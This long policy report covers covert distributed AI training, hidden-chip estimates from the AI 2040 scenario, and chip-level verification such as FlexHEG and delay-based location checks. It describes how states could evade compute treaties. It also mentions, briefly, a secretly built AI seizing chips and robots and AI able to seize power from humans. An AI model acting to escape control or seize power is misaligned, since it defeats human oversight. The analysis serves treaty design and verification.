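In the example of 100,000 H100e at a hundred sites, each site would have about 125 servers. By Koopmanschap and Barten's floor-space allowance, the servers would fit in 260 square meters, about the size of a large shop. The project could rent existing buildings, so there might be no construction to photograph. It would not need new transmission lines or large cooling towers, and each site's electricity bill would look like that of a mid-sized business.

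One of these sites could break a low limit by itself. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100e perform 10²⁴ operations in a month and 10²⁵ in less than ten months. Marin, an open research project, shows that this is realistic. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that Marin is training a 535-billion-parameter model on 11 racks of Nvidia chips, equivalent to roughly 1,800 H100s, and plans to perform 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations in about three months. A few weeks into the run, Hall wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that it was going "almost boringly well".

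Linking the sites matters more under a looser limit, such as 10²⁷ operations. With the 2.5-fold penalty, the hundred sites would need almost two years to do what the same chips could do at one site in nine or ten months. To finish in nine or ten months, they would need about 250,000 H100e. Splitting up the project therefore makes it harder to see from above but easier to detect through missing chips.

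The penalty applies mainly to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the best ones. Sites can generate these attempts separately. Epoch AI reports that the developer Prime Intellect has coordinated more than 800 machines this way. Once training is finished, each site can run its own copies of the model with almost no contact with the others.

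More sites also mean more people who might talk. Rahman points out that someone has to buy, install and repair the equipment at every site. Each site may also involve landlords, electricians and fire inspectors. If each of the hundred sites had an independent 1% chance of being discovered per year, the chance that at least one would be discovered within a year would be 63%. To keep the network's yearly risk at 20%, the project would have to keep the risk at each site to about 0.2%. A state could do this more easily than a company by using military bases and telephone exchanges, where locked rooms full of servers are normal and the staff are already sworn to secrecy.

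The registration threshold determines what inspectors can do with one site. If the treaty exempts clusters of up to 1,000 H100e, each of the hundred buildings is legal on its own, and an inspector who finds one still has to prove that it belongs to a larger network. If the threshold is 16 H100e, each building is itself a violation, and a violator would need thousands of sites to keep every one exempt. The last column below extends Epoch AI's trend far beyond the experiments it is based on.

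| Largest cluster exempt from registration | Sites needed for 100,000 H100e | Power per site | Computation needed, compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 | 13 MW | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 H100e | 100 | 1.3 MW | 2.5 times |
| 100 H100e | 1,000 | 130 kW | 4 times |
| 16 H100e | 6,250 | 21 kW | 5.5 times |

Governments have so far considered much larger clusters. A US executive order, in force from 2023 to January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. With a low threshold, inspectors have to deal with many more harmless owners. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that it would make tracking more difficult and intrusive. Rahman replies that ordinary research workstations, with four to eight chips, would remain exempt even under his rule.

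### Traffic between the sites

The sites have to exchange updates over the internet, which a single data center would not need to do. Kryś and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest checking how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses. The same check could also expose a customer who splits a run among several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold, but only if the companies compare their records.

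The volume of data sent between sites is small enough to hide. If the hundred sites trained a model with 400 billion parameters, compressed their updates as Covenant-72B did, and exchanged them every 20 minutes, each site would send about 11 gigabytes per round. That is roughly 70 megabits a second on average, which an ordinary business connection can handle. Each site would receive a similar amount if a central server averaged the updates and compressed the result. Rahman's smaller sites need less than 40 megabits a second, which is below the average upload speed of an American home connection.

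Inspectors also would not see a distinctive timing pattern in the traffic. Encryption hides the contents, and the sites can spread each transfer over the whole round, add random pauses, or route it through intermediaries. Rahman therefore rates monitoring by internet providers as very ineffective against both companies and states. A government could also use its own fiber network, where foreign inspectors could not see the traffic at all.

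Traffic records would be more useful after inspectors had found one site, since its network equipment might show where it sent updates. Inspectors would need to copy those records before the operators could erase them, and to visit the other sites at the same time. Shutting down one site would barely slow the project. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a training method designed to cope with broken hardware, in which the central server waits only for a minimum number of sites and leaves out the rest. The team simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. The chips spent 80% of their time on useful work when divided into eight independent groups, compared with 40% when they trained as one group. The same design would help a covert project keep training after a raid.

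### How serious the gap is

Rahman thinks the gap in enforcement already exists and is growing. Epoch AI agrees that training a frontier model over the internet is probably feasible but doubts that decentralized developers will gather enough chips this decade. The largest decentralized training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years. Based on the size of past volunteer computing projects and the Bitcoin network, Epoch AI thinks this growth could last another three to six years, which may or may not be long enough to catch up.

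These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI is writing about companies and volunteers who have to attract computing power from others. A state that had diverted 100,000 H100e from its own factories would not need to do so. It would not have to catch up with the frontier either, since a permanent ceiling does not move. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade. A site that uses as much power as a mid-sized business could already exceed a ceiling near 10²⁴ operations. Exceeding one near 10²⁷ would still take a very large number of chips, and a good chip register would be the main obstacle.

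The most informative technical evidence would be a training run across a hundred or more sites, at 10²⁵ operations or above, compared with a central run on the same data. If the distributed model needed only two or three times the computation to match the central one, Rahman's estimates would be roughly right or even cautious. If it needed far more, violators would have to use fewer and larger sites, which are easier to find. Governments could also test detection directly by having one team run a hundred small sites while another tried to find them using only the powers a treaty would grant. No one appears to have published such a test. Both experiments could become less relevant as training needs less computation. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching a leading open-weight model with about 50 times less computation, and a saving of that size could let one small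 site train a model that would otherwise need many.

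## An estimate of what a covert project could achieve

A government deciding how hard to search for hidden chips needs to know what a violator could do with them. The most detailed public estimate is in *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit research group. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, the US-China deal that Forethought criticized for piling up compute.

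In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to stop racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Both declare their chips, pause new training runs, and gather the chips in licensed data centers that the other side may audit. Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling that they raise together, and developers must publish nearly all their AI research. By 2035 AI matches top human experts, and the ceiling stays fixed for about five years while researchers work out how to make stronger systems safe. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan essentially an arms control deal.

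This ceiling rises, unlike a permanent one, and its designers expect the deal to end. But they assume that each government will cheat if it can, so they had to estimate how many chips a government could hide and how much AI progress it could make with them.

### How many chips stay hidden

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes how the two governments trace existing chips. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e declare their chips first. Within a year, the governments account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100e. They still cannot trace about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Analysts later find half of that 1% in data centers visible in satellite images. To find the rest, the governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes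 forward.

A state that planned to cheat would start before the deal. The team's supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year ahead. Given the untraced sales, the obvious routes are to buy through dealers who keep no records and to write off working chips as dead. If both governments are competent, the supplement gives an 80% chance that China could collect between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. There might well be ambiguous evidence, which American officials would have to interpret.

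The scenario includes a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, and the team expects the project to fail. A dam is a sensible choice because it can supply cooling water, as well as power that doesn't pass through the public grid. A single large site with 500,000 H100s would draw an estimated 750 megawatts, while chips three years newer would need about 180 megawatts for the same work.

Figures for the hidden share vary, and they don't all measure the same thing. The team assumes the world will have about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, ten times as many as at the end of 2025.

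| Share of the world's compute | What it counts | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Existing chips that the two governments fail to trace | 3 million |
| About 1% | The most that either side could still be hiding after the first year | 2 million |
| 0.1–1.4% | What China could divert without giving clear proof | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| 0.75% | Median for a Chinese covert project, before allowing for later discovery | 1.5 million |
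| 0.25% | The covert project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 |

The first row comes from Astral Codex Ten, which reports that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The untraced chips would include dead ones and ones scattered among private buyers, so no single project would control them all. The essay also applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone. If China held 9% of the world's compute, as Epoch AI's smuggling estimates for 2025 imply, 1.5% of its chips would be 270,000 H100e, which is much closer to the 500,000 in the last row than to the 3 million in the first.

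Past smuggling suggests that these shares may be too low. By the end of 2025, smugglers had moved roughly 3% of the world's AI compute into China, twice the top of the supplement's range. The comparison is loose because many of those chips may be in ordinary data centers that a declaration would reveal.

An earlier deal would leave a covert project with fewer chips. If the total stock were 20 million H100e, roughly the level at the end of 2025, the same shares would give the project between 20,000 and 280,000 H100e.

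### Where the decade comes from

According to Astral Codex Ten, the team calculates that a project with the untraced 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A member of the team has explained the intuition behind such estimates, which is that AI research depends heavily on compute. About half of the 200 million H100e in the scenario are used for this research, and a covert project with 500,000 H100e would have 1/200 of that amount.

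That gap can be converted into a slowdown. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion, the runaway burst of AI-driven research in Forethought's critique, six times slower, with an 80% chance that the slowdown is between 3.5 and 8 times. If the sixfold rule holds at every scale, a project with R times less compute is slower by a factor of 6^(log₁₀ R), which is about 62 for R = 200.

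The team also estimates that an unrestrained race would take about a year to get from AI that automates coding to AI that could seize power from humans. Multiplying that year by the slowdown gives a rough version of the estimate, though the team's full model has more parts. The last column assumes that the year-long race needs only the compute of one leading developer, for which 20 million H100e is an illustrative guess.

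| Hidden H100e | Years needed, compared with all 100 million research chips | Years needed, compared with one developer's 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 62 | 18 |
| 1.5 million | 26 | 7.5 |
| 3 million | 15 | 4 |

The middle column supports the claim of more than a decade, even for 3 million chips. The last column supports it only for small projects. The result is also sensitive to Larsen's factor. With 500,000 chips against 100 million, raising the factor from 3.5 to 8 raises the estimate from 18 to 120 years, and nobody has tested the rule across a 200-fold difference in compute. Larsen says most of the team's uncertainty about the factor comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

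What a covert project could achieve also depends on when the deal starts. Plan A begins about a year before AI can automate coding, so a covert project would first have to reach that stage by itself. The team is much more worried about covert projects if the deal comes later, because each side would already have a capable AI researcher when it hid its chips. The deal could easily come that late. Hamamoto reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, gave about a 50% chance that AI will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. In the scenario, that automation would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing.

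Larsen writes that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty". He thinks more work could improve the analysis a great deal, so the estimate of a decade should not be treated as settled.

### Fewer chips every year

Gaining a decisive advantage is also much harder than breaking a ceiling. At 40% of peak speed, 500,000 H100e would pass 10²⁷ operations, the loosest limit in the treaty proposals, in about two months, and the owner could keep running them for years. Each year, algorithmic progress also makes a fixed ceiling easier to break.

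If training a forbidden model takes N chips today and methods improve by a factor of g each year, training the same model after t years takes N/gᵗ chips for a run of the same length. The table starts from 100,000 chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that methods were improving about sixfold a year. The threefold rate is the older estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. In the last column, 16 chips is the largest cluster that owners could leave unregistered under the draft treaty that Rahman tested.

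| Yearly improvement | Chips needed after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 13 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Threefold | 410 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Twofold | 3,100 | 98 | 1 | 13 |
| 1.2-fold | 41,000 | 17,000 | 2,800 | 49 |

The smallest numbers are not reliable forecasts, partly because thirteen chips may not have enough memory to hold the model. The measured gains also come from developers whose training runs were growing, and some of their methods may save little in a small run. One participant in the online discussion of the scenario thought about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, progress would slow sharply for anyone without a large cluster, including most violators.

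However, no known floor would stop the decline in time. By a common but very rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the peak speed of one H100. Twenty years at that rate comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations, which is below even the lowest limit in the treaty proposals. This figure leaves out the head start that evolution gave the brain, but it suggests that learning to do what an educated adult can do might not require a large data center if someone found the right method.

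Progress could also come in jumps. Magic's reported saving of about fifty times would equal, in one step, more than two years of progress at sixfold a year, or five and a half years at twofold a year. If inspectors had set their registration threshold by the average rate, it would suddenly be far too high.

### Whether a ceiling would slow the research

A ceiling would probably slow algorithmic progress, because researchers test new methods by training models. With fewer chips for research, they could try fewer ideas, and they could not test any at a scale the ceiling forbids. Fewer investors would fund the work if nobody could sell the resulting stronger model.

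*AI 2040* also describes an indefinite halt, called Plan S, that bans all research into better algorithms. In Hamamoto's account of the scenario, such research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, talented people leave the field, and progress slows by at least a factor of ten. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute likewise propose an agreement that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs.

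The bottom row of the table shows a tenfold slowdown, in which sixfold progress takes ten years instead of one, or about 1.2-fold a year. That would be a great success for a 20-year treaty, since a violator would still need 2,800 chips at the end. But it would only delay the problem for a permanent ceiling, from the fifth year to the forty-ninth.

Some critics find a smaller slowdown more likely. One, writing in the discussion of the scenario that the AI Futures Project took part in, imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter. By the time American regulators raise the matter with their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. The critic doubted that governments could slow progress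 more than twofold by regulating such methods, and trusted them much more to control physical things such as chips and factories. If governments only halved the pace of sixfold progress, 16 chips would be enough in about ten years instead of five.

The central question in the dispute is how much of AI progress depends on large experiments. Inspectors can look for large experiments with the methods they use to find forbidden training runs, but they have no comparable way to find an idea that a few people worked out on paper and tried on a small machine.

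### Published, stolen and copied methods

A covert project can use methods developed by others if it can get them. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and its rivals built their companies on it. Plan A would require nearly all AI research to be published but would let developers keep their trained models private.

The team has two reasons for this. The first is that publication should slow progress, because companies will spend less on research if competitors can use the results at once. Critics replied that companies would still profit from being first, and according to one account of a podcast interview, Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's six authors, accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. The second reason is that methods tend to leak anyway. Because a covert project can copy algorithms but not chips, Plan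 A lets legal AI advance mainly by adding chips and holds back new algorithms.

That makes sense when the aim is to keep legal AI ahead of hidden AI. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100e by 2034, which is 120,000 times as many as a covert project with 500,000. Hamamoto notes that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts the economic boom behind such numbers, which includes growth of about 50% in a single year. With a smaller boom, the hidden chips would be a larger share of the world's total.

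Under a fixed ceiling, the legal chips provide no such protection, because a published method helps a covert project exceed the ceiling however many chips everyone else has. But publication would also let inspectors calculate how many chips a violation now takes using the best public methods, and they could lower the registration threshold to match. They would still have to leave a margin for any methods the covert project had discovered by itself.

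The alternative is to keep advanced methods secret. Another critic in the discussion wanted to limit advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, under criminal penalties, and pointed out that the United States has long restricted what experts may publish about military radar and nuclear weapons. Chinese officials would be constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, so that neither side need fear being left behind. Another participant objected that both governments would then know any extremely efficient method, and each could run it without the other's knowledge. Such secrecy would keep methods from companies and smaller states but do little about the two governments best able to hide chips.

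Secrets also get stolen. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April, Lohn (2026) argued that China's motive to steal AI was growing because the leading models had begun to offer a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. Lohn listed trained models, algorithms and the practical know-how of training, much of it unwritten, among the likely targets. The defenses against theft are not strong. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, describes how the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. A major intelligence service could probably do the same.

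A third route is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Distilling a permitted model would not normally carry a covert project far above the ceiling, since the permitted model is below it. But it would let the project reach the ceiling with little computing power and save its hidden chips for going beyond it. Larsen lists theft and distillation among the problems that need more research. The scenario assumes that governments can eventually agree on whether developers can prevent the theft of trained models, and Larsen accepts that the plan partly depends on this.

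### When everyone else stands still

Plan A's designers do not believe their deal could last, and Astral Codex Ten gives the reasons. Political agreements decay, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. The untraced chips might produce a decisive advantage after a decade or so. Once a dangerous model needs only the hardware of a university department, no agreement between distrustful states can work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines. Preventing any improvement in chips and algorithms might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. The team would rather use the time the deal provides to make advanced AI safe, and finish within a decade or two.

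Plan S is much closer to a permanent ceiling. The team is sympathetic to it and thinks it might be better than Plan A, but expects it "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so".

Covert projects are part of the reason. In the discussion, a member of the team argued that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, where legal AI keeps getting stronger, but might bring a great deal under Plan S. By 2040, after a ten-year halt, the covert project might have improved its methods tenfold or a hundredfold. It could be a few years from fully automating AI research, and a few more from superintelligence, while everyone else still had the models of 2030. The same member did not think it obvious what result the team's model would give for such a case. This is the closest *AI 2040* comes to estimating what a covert project could do under a permanent ceiling,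 and it is much less reassuring than the estimate of "north of a decade" with legal AI far ahead.

The critic who preferred to control physical things was less worried about a covert project. That critic's proposal would go further than a halt on research by destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make new ones. The critic argued that two governments willing to do this would be frightened of AI themselves, so neither would want a covert project, and that spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding one anyway. The hidden chips would fail after about five years, with no replacements to buy. Even if the project built a superior AI, it would have few other chips or robots for the AI to use, and an attempt to build them in large numbers would be easy to see. Under Plan A, by contrast, a secretly built AI might seize a small share of an enormous legal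 stock of chips and robots and become powerful very quickly.

The shortage of chips and robots would probably lengthen breakout time, perhaps by years, and a ceiling could be designed to create that shortage. The chips' five-year lifetime would matter less to a state that kept some of them switched off. The argument from fear is the weakest of these. As another participant replied, each government could gain power over the other by secretly exceeding any limit they agreed on, so fear might only lead them to agree on a lower limit and then break it.

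The team is more confident that covert projects would be found than readers might infer from its estimates of hidden chips. The median of 1.5 million H100e does not account for the chance that someone discovers the project later, and one team member thinks a project with 500,000 H100e would very likely be discovered. In the scenario, both sides are almost certain by 2040 that no covert project exists, but this relies on lie detectors and AI auditors that do not yet exist in the required form.

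Several participants favored a compromise that would restrict the supply of chips but not algorithms. Larsen considers this more enforceable than the published version of Plan A. It would also answer Forethought's objection to piling up compute. One supporter thought that heavy restrictions on chips could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A permanent ceiling would need further measures by the end of that time, because algorithms would have kept improving.

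## Chips that report or limit their own use

A chip register lists where each chip should be, but inspectors must visit to learn whether it is still there and how its owner has used it. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could supply some of that information remotely. Engineers have designed devices that would count a chip's operations or estimate its location, then send inspectors a signed report containing none of the owner's models or data.

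### The parts of a FlexHEG

The most complete design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. In *Part II* of a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain how engineers could build one.

Its central part is the guarantee processor, a small computer beside the AI chip. In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through the guarantee processor or a buffer that the processor can read. The processor would need only about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to repeat a randomly chosen 0.5% of the chip's calculations. If an owner gave false descriptions of 1,000 calculations and could not predict which ones the processor would repeat, the chance that it would catch none of them would be about 0.5%.

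A sealed enclosure protects the processor from its owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version that also contains the AI chip and all its memory. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one also has sensors, such as a fine mesh of wires in its walls. If someone drills through, the sensors trigger a reaction, such as erasing the device's secret keys or destroying the chip with a surge of voltage.

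Tamper evidence is enough if the device only reports past use, because inspectors can discover the tampering later. If the device also has to prevent forbidden use, it must disable the chip before the owner can remove the controls.

The guarantee processor keeps a log and signs its reports with a private key stored inside the enclosure. Anyone with the matching public key can check which device signed a report and whether someone has altered it since. This process is called attestation. The final part is a set of software rules that authorized parties can update. The rules might limit the number of operations in a training run or the number of chips that may work together.

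### One training job from start to finish

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10²⁵ operations, and a company plans a run of 6 × 10²⁴ on 10,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it takes about 17 days. Under Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting operations, it would go like this:

1. The operators switch every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets its count to zero.
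2. The company lists the chips that will work together. Their guarantee processors exchange encryption keys, so that no other chip can read the data they send each other.
3. The company loads its training text. The processors record a hash of the text, a short code that would change if anyone altered it. An auditor who has sampled the text signs the same hash to confirm that people wrote it and that it does not conceal the results of an earlier run.
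4. Each processor counts its own chip's operations. When a chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a list of the latest counts for every chip that contributed. The receiving processor adds any new entries to its own list and keeps the higher count for each chip.
5. If the total approaches 10²⁵, the processors stop the chips or refuse to certify the result, depending on the treaty's rules.
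6. The company exports the finished model with a signed certificate giving the total, 6 × 10²⁴. Inspectors check the signature without seeing the model.

The lists prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Separate entries for A and B give the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

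The same method would work for training spread over a hundred small sites, because the lists would be sent with the updates, but every chip would need a device.

The scheme is weakest where data enters from outside. An owner could train a model up to the limit, export it without its certificate, and load it, disguised as training data, into a supposedly new run. Auditors might catch this by sampling the data, or the devices could refuse data less than three months old. Petrie and Aarne calculate that if each run were limited to 10²⁶ operations, this delay would stretch a series of runs totaling 10²⁷ operations to at least 30 months. That could be enough for a temporary agreement, but a permanent ceiling would still need the auditors.

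The count may also omit work that leaves nothing in the final data, such as failed attempts at problems during reinforcement learning. One advantage is that, as algorithms improved, treaty members could lower the limit by updating the rules on devices already in use.

### Finding a chip by the delay of its reply

Location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometers a second. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply arrives t seconds after the server sent the number, the chip must be within c·t/2 of the server, where c is the speed of light. The distance is divided by two because the signal travels there and back.

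If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 300,000 × 0.004 / 2 = 600 kilometers, so it cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometers away. But if the chip also needs 10 milliseconds to compute its signature, the reply takes 14 milliseconds, the radius grows to 2,100 kilometers, and the check no longer rules out Hainan.

Every millisecond the chip spends processing adds 150 kilometers to how far away it could be. Subtracting a standard processing time would be risky, because an owner who found a faster way to sign could use the time saved to answer from farther away. It would be safer for the chip to reply at once with a short code based on a secret key and send the slower signature afterward.

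In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested whether signal delays could show where rented chips were. They assumed that signals travel at two-thirds of the speed of light, as they do in ordinary optical fiber. A measuring point near an Nvidia B200 got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the chip had to be within 79 kilometers of that point. Combined measurements from 168 points placed the chip within 44 kilometers of the data center its provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried.

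A state could build a radio link or use hollow fiber, both of which carry signals faster than ordinary fiber, so inspectors checking a state should assume that signals travel at the full speed of light. That assumption would increase the 79 kilometers to 118.

Precision depends on having trusted servers nearby. For a chip in Bulgaria, Alpay and Alpay relied on more distant points, the closest of which gave a radius of 3,168 kilometers, so the result was consistent with both Sofia and Reykjavik. In the B200 test, they discarded a 169th point because its reply was physically impossible for its registered location. Treaty inspectors would want servers whose positions they had checked themselves.

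An owner can delay a reply, which enlarges the area where the chip could be but cannot make a distant chip seem close. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that a chip has moved. Avellar warns that owners could use fast private cables to make a chip seem closer than it is. This would fool a method that assumes normal internet speeds, but not one that assumes signals travel at the speed of light. An owner could also take over one of the trusted servers, or extract a chip's secret key and put a copy in another device near the server.

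Some chips will not respond because they are broken, in storage or switched off. For US export controls, Avellar suggests choosing chips at random and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Treaty inspectors could have owners deliver chips to the inspectors' own offices. The deadline would leave little time to bring a chip back from another country.

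Even a radius of 44 kilometers is too wide to identify a building, so location checks could reveal that a thousand chips had moved to another province, but not that they had moved to a hidden building across the street. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, points out that strong FlexHEGs would make location checks unnecessary, because inspectors could rely on the chips' limits wherever the chips were.

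### Progress by late 2026

Location checking is much closer to routine use than FlexHEG. Avellar reports that engineers have tested a basic version on H100s and cites estimates of less than $1 million for the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report that Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect against theft.

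Nvidia offers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, each chip signs measurements of its firmware (its built-in software) and settings, and the company's servers compare them with the expected values. This attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older H100. The software can also estimate a chip's location from signal delays, about as precisely as ordinary internet services do, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Customers choose whether to install the software, so a smuggler could leave it off.

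The US Congress is considering whether to make such checks compulsory for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account.

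In November, the bill was one of three on chip security that Congress might add to the annual defense act, whose final text was due in December. Even if the bill passes, it might not lead to location checks. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require some security measure, and periodic audits would meet that requirement (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

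FlexHEG remains a research project. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027 and thought an outside team could develop a working version for $10–100 million. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said that FlexHEG reports, on-chip operation counters and hardware off-switches still needed research and development.

An early FlexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use in detail. Researchers are now studying how well they can identify a chip's work from such measurements. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 930 genuine five-second recordings from an Nvidia H200 and 680 adversarial ones. The recordings cover 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work.

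The best evidence on enclosures comes from the small security devices that banks and governments use to protect cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and the company Private Machines sold four devices with the highest US security rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against state attackers among the unsolved problems.

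An AI chip is harder to seal than a security device because a B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat. The enclosure has to let air or liquid through without giving an attacker a way in. Sealing the chips also complicates repairs. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips that Avellar cites, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a 28% chance of needing a replacement chip within a year and 80% within five years. Inspectors would have to supervise each repair, or the owner would have to install spare chips in advance and leave the broken ones inside.

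### The argument over backdoors

A device that reports on its owner to foreign inspectors could also be used for spying or sabotage. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to read or control a device. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and published a reply titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." When Nvidia announced its monitoring software that December, Evertiq (2025) reported that Chinese regulators had asked whether the software's location feature could be used for monitoring. Nvidia again denied that its chips contained tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

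Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it would not require backdoors or kill switches, and the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill explicitly forbids them. Answering a location check does not let the server stop the chip. However, Foster's original plan, as Reuters described it in 2025, would also have prevented unlicensed chips from starting up. Chinese officials therefore had some reason to suspect that tracking might lead to remote control, although that does not show that the H20 contained a backdoor.

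A treaty that used FlexHEG to enforce a limit would put a kill switch in every chip. Its members would have to agree on who controlled the switch and make sure nobody had a secret one. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design, then scanning randomly chosen processors to check that they match it. Each device could also contain three processors from different manufacturers and act only when at least two agreed.

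These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it. A state that helped design the enclosure might leave a subtle weakness in it, such as a vulnerability to a particular kind of laser. It could later use the weakness to bypass its own limits or sabotage a rival's chips.

Relying on one company to check the signatures would also be a problem, because China would be unlikely to accept reports that only Nvidia's servers could verify. Petrie and Aarne propose that every party monitoring production publish its own list of the devices' public keys, so that others can look for discrepancies.

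### Chips without the device

About 20 million frontier AI chips already in use have no FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to their leading designs. The older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. But because the ceiling would stay fixed, an H100 could still help someone exceed it in 2040.

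Governments would therefore have to scrap the older chips or add devices to them. Updating the firmware might not be enough. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is strong enough, and an owner who could reinstall it might remove the new controls.

Petrie and Aarne think the most promising part to replace is the network card, which connects servers to one another. But in a modern rack, chips exchange most of their data through separate links that bypass the card. A rack with the computing power of about 160 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in six months without sending that data through the card. The card could also read the chips' memory directly, but a sophisticated owner might be able to feed it false data.

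Undeclared smuggled chips would not get the new cards, and chips from a secret factory would be made without a device. But if every lawful chip carried a device, inspectors who found a chip without one would know at once that it was illegal.

### Decades to open the box

An owner can buy one device, take it apart in a laboratory and practice until an attack leaves no trace. As with missing chips, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of exposing an owner who had opened 1% of the enclosures, but only if inspectors always recognized the damage. The chance would fall to 78% if they recognized it half the time, and to zero if the attack left no trace.

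The table shows how likely an enclosure design is to last if an owner has a fixed chance each year of discovering such an attack. The yearly chances are assumptions, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Yearly chance of an undetectable attack | Still secure after 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
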